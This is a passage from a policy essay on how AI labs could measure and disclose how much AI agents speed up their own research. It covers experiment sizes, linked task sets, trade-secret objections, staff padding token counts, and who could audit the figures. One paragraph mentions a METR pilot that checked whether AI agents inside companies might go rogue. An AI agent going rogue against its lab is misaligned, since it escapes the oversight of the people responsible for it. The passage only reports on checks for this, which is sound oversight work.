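where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time and d is the logarithm of the speed-up. This gives a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If s is 1, so that tasks commonly differ in length by a factor of two or three, the lab needs about 33 tasks in each group to detect a halving of the time. To detect a 20% cut it needs about 320.

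Getting people to take part would be harder than finding enough tasks, as METR learned when developers held back work they didn't want to do by hand. In a milder version, the lab could cap agent use at $300 a day for a random half of its researchers for a month and leave the others without a limit. The difference in how much work the two groups finished would show what the use above $300 was worth, which is a better guide to the effect of adding more agents than the average value of agent use.

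Fixed task sets give every new model the same jobs, so changes in the work don't affect the comparison. Anthropic already does this with its test of how much Claude can speed up training code, and METR's autumn pilot did it with people using two models. Chan and colleagues propose comparing three groups on the same tasks: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If people with AI do no better than AI alone, people no longer add anything to that kind of task.

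Task sets stop being useful, though, when models reach the top score or learn the answers in training. A lab can link an old set to a new one by running the same model on both, much as statisticians link price indexes when the goods in them change. If model B is twice as fast as model A on the old tasks, and model C is 1.5 times as fast as B on the new ones, C counts as three times as fast as A. Each link adds some error. The lab would also have to record the agents' hours, which METR's pilot didn't count.

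### Objections to publishing

Trade secrets are the most serious objection. Chan and colleagues rate the compute breakdown as highly sensitive because it reveals a lab's resources and how productively the lab uses them. They note that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for the main stage of training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR accepted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

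Many useful figures reveal much less than that. A lab could publish an index of agent hours with January set to 100, or a ratio such as OpenAI's 3.1, after a six-month delay. Anthropic's filing gave the growth of internal use without its size. Industry totals reveal even less about each lab, but only if enough labs take part. With two labs, each can subtract its own number to get the other's, while with five, each learns only the sum of the other four. Security is a better reason to withhold lists of what agents may do without approval than to withhold monthly totals, because those lists could show an attacker where to look.

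Another objection is that logging doesn't keep up with changes in tools, which is why OpenAI's counts miss some use. A lab could count requests when they reach the computers that run its models, because every tool has to send them there. That count would still miss the use of other companies' models, and the lab would need tags to separate coding agents from training rollouts. Whenever the lab changed its method, it could count one month both ways. If the old method gave 100 and the new one 125, it would multiply the counts for earlier months by 1.25. This assumes that the old method always missed the same share, so the lab should also publish its estimate of what it misses.

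Staff may also inflate token counts when their employer ranks them, as Meta's leaderboard does for teams. Suppose OpenAI's researchers padded their 3.1 agent-workdays by 30% without getting more done. An analyst who assumed each agent-workday was worth 0.3 human workdays would raise the estimate of uplift from 1.93 to 2.21. If the lab had measured the uplift of 1.93 by experiment, the analyst would conclude that each agent-workday was worth 0.23 human workdays, and the estimate of the agents' total contribution would not change. Padding therefore does much less harm when a lab also measures value. A lab can discourage padding by publishing totals without ranking anyone. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, and the same rule could apply to tokens.

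### Who could check the figures

Outsiders have reason to want labs' reports checked. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A lab that sells coding agents also has a commercial reason to exaggerate how much its own staff use them.

| Checker | What it could see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor, through securities filings | Research spending and the rule for dividing the cost of shared chips | No agent hours, research phases or uplift |
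| Yearly compliance auditor | Whether the lab follows its own measurement rules | May not test the numbers themselves |
| Embedded evaluator | Logs, raw data and interviews with staff | The lab may redact the findings |
| Government body such as CAISI | The same measurements from several labs | Depends on what labs submit, and may not publish it |

Securities filings carry the strongest penalty for false figures, since investors can sue. The public learned from a filing that the value of Anthropic's internal use had passed its monthly personnel costs. But a company that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't have to file, and no accounting rule seems to require a separate line for internal inference.

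Other auditors' access depends on their brief. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that audits under this standard check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand the work. A lab could presumably pass such an audit and still publish a badly wrong count of agent hours. Bodkin and colleagues also describe a four-level audit scale by Miles Brundage and others. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access to a company for months and could interview its staff.

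METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 came close to that, on more open terms than in the spring. For the review of the February risk report, Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. In November, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

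An evaluator that works with several labs could also apply one definition to all of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might go rogue. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Labs may be less willing to let outsiders publish findings on what makes research faster than findings on safety, because competitors could copy what makes research faster.

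Someone also has to request the check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in how the company is run, can request an outside review of its risk reports. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

A checker with access to the lab could first test whether the chip hours it reports for training, experiments, customers and agents account for all the chips it owns and rents. Cloud providers' invoices would give an independent figure for the rented chips. This would catch missing hours, but not agents' work that the lab had filed under experiments, since the total would stay the same. To find that, the checker would have to open individual jobs. If the lab had misfiled 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one misfiled job about 95% of the time. The comprehension audits that Bodkin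 and colleagues propose could supply a different sample, made up of pieces of work that may involve hundreds of agent runs. The auditors could ask the people responsible for each piece how many hours they had spent on it.
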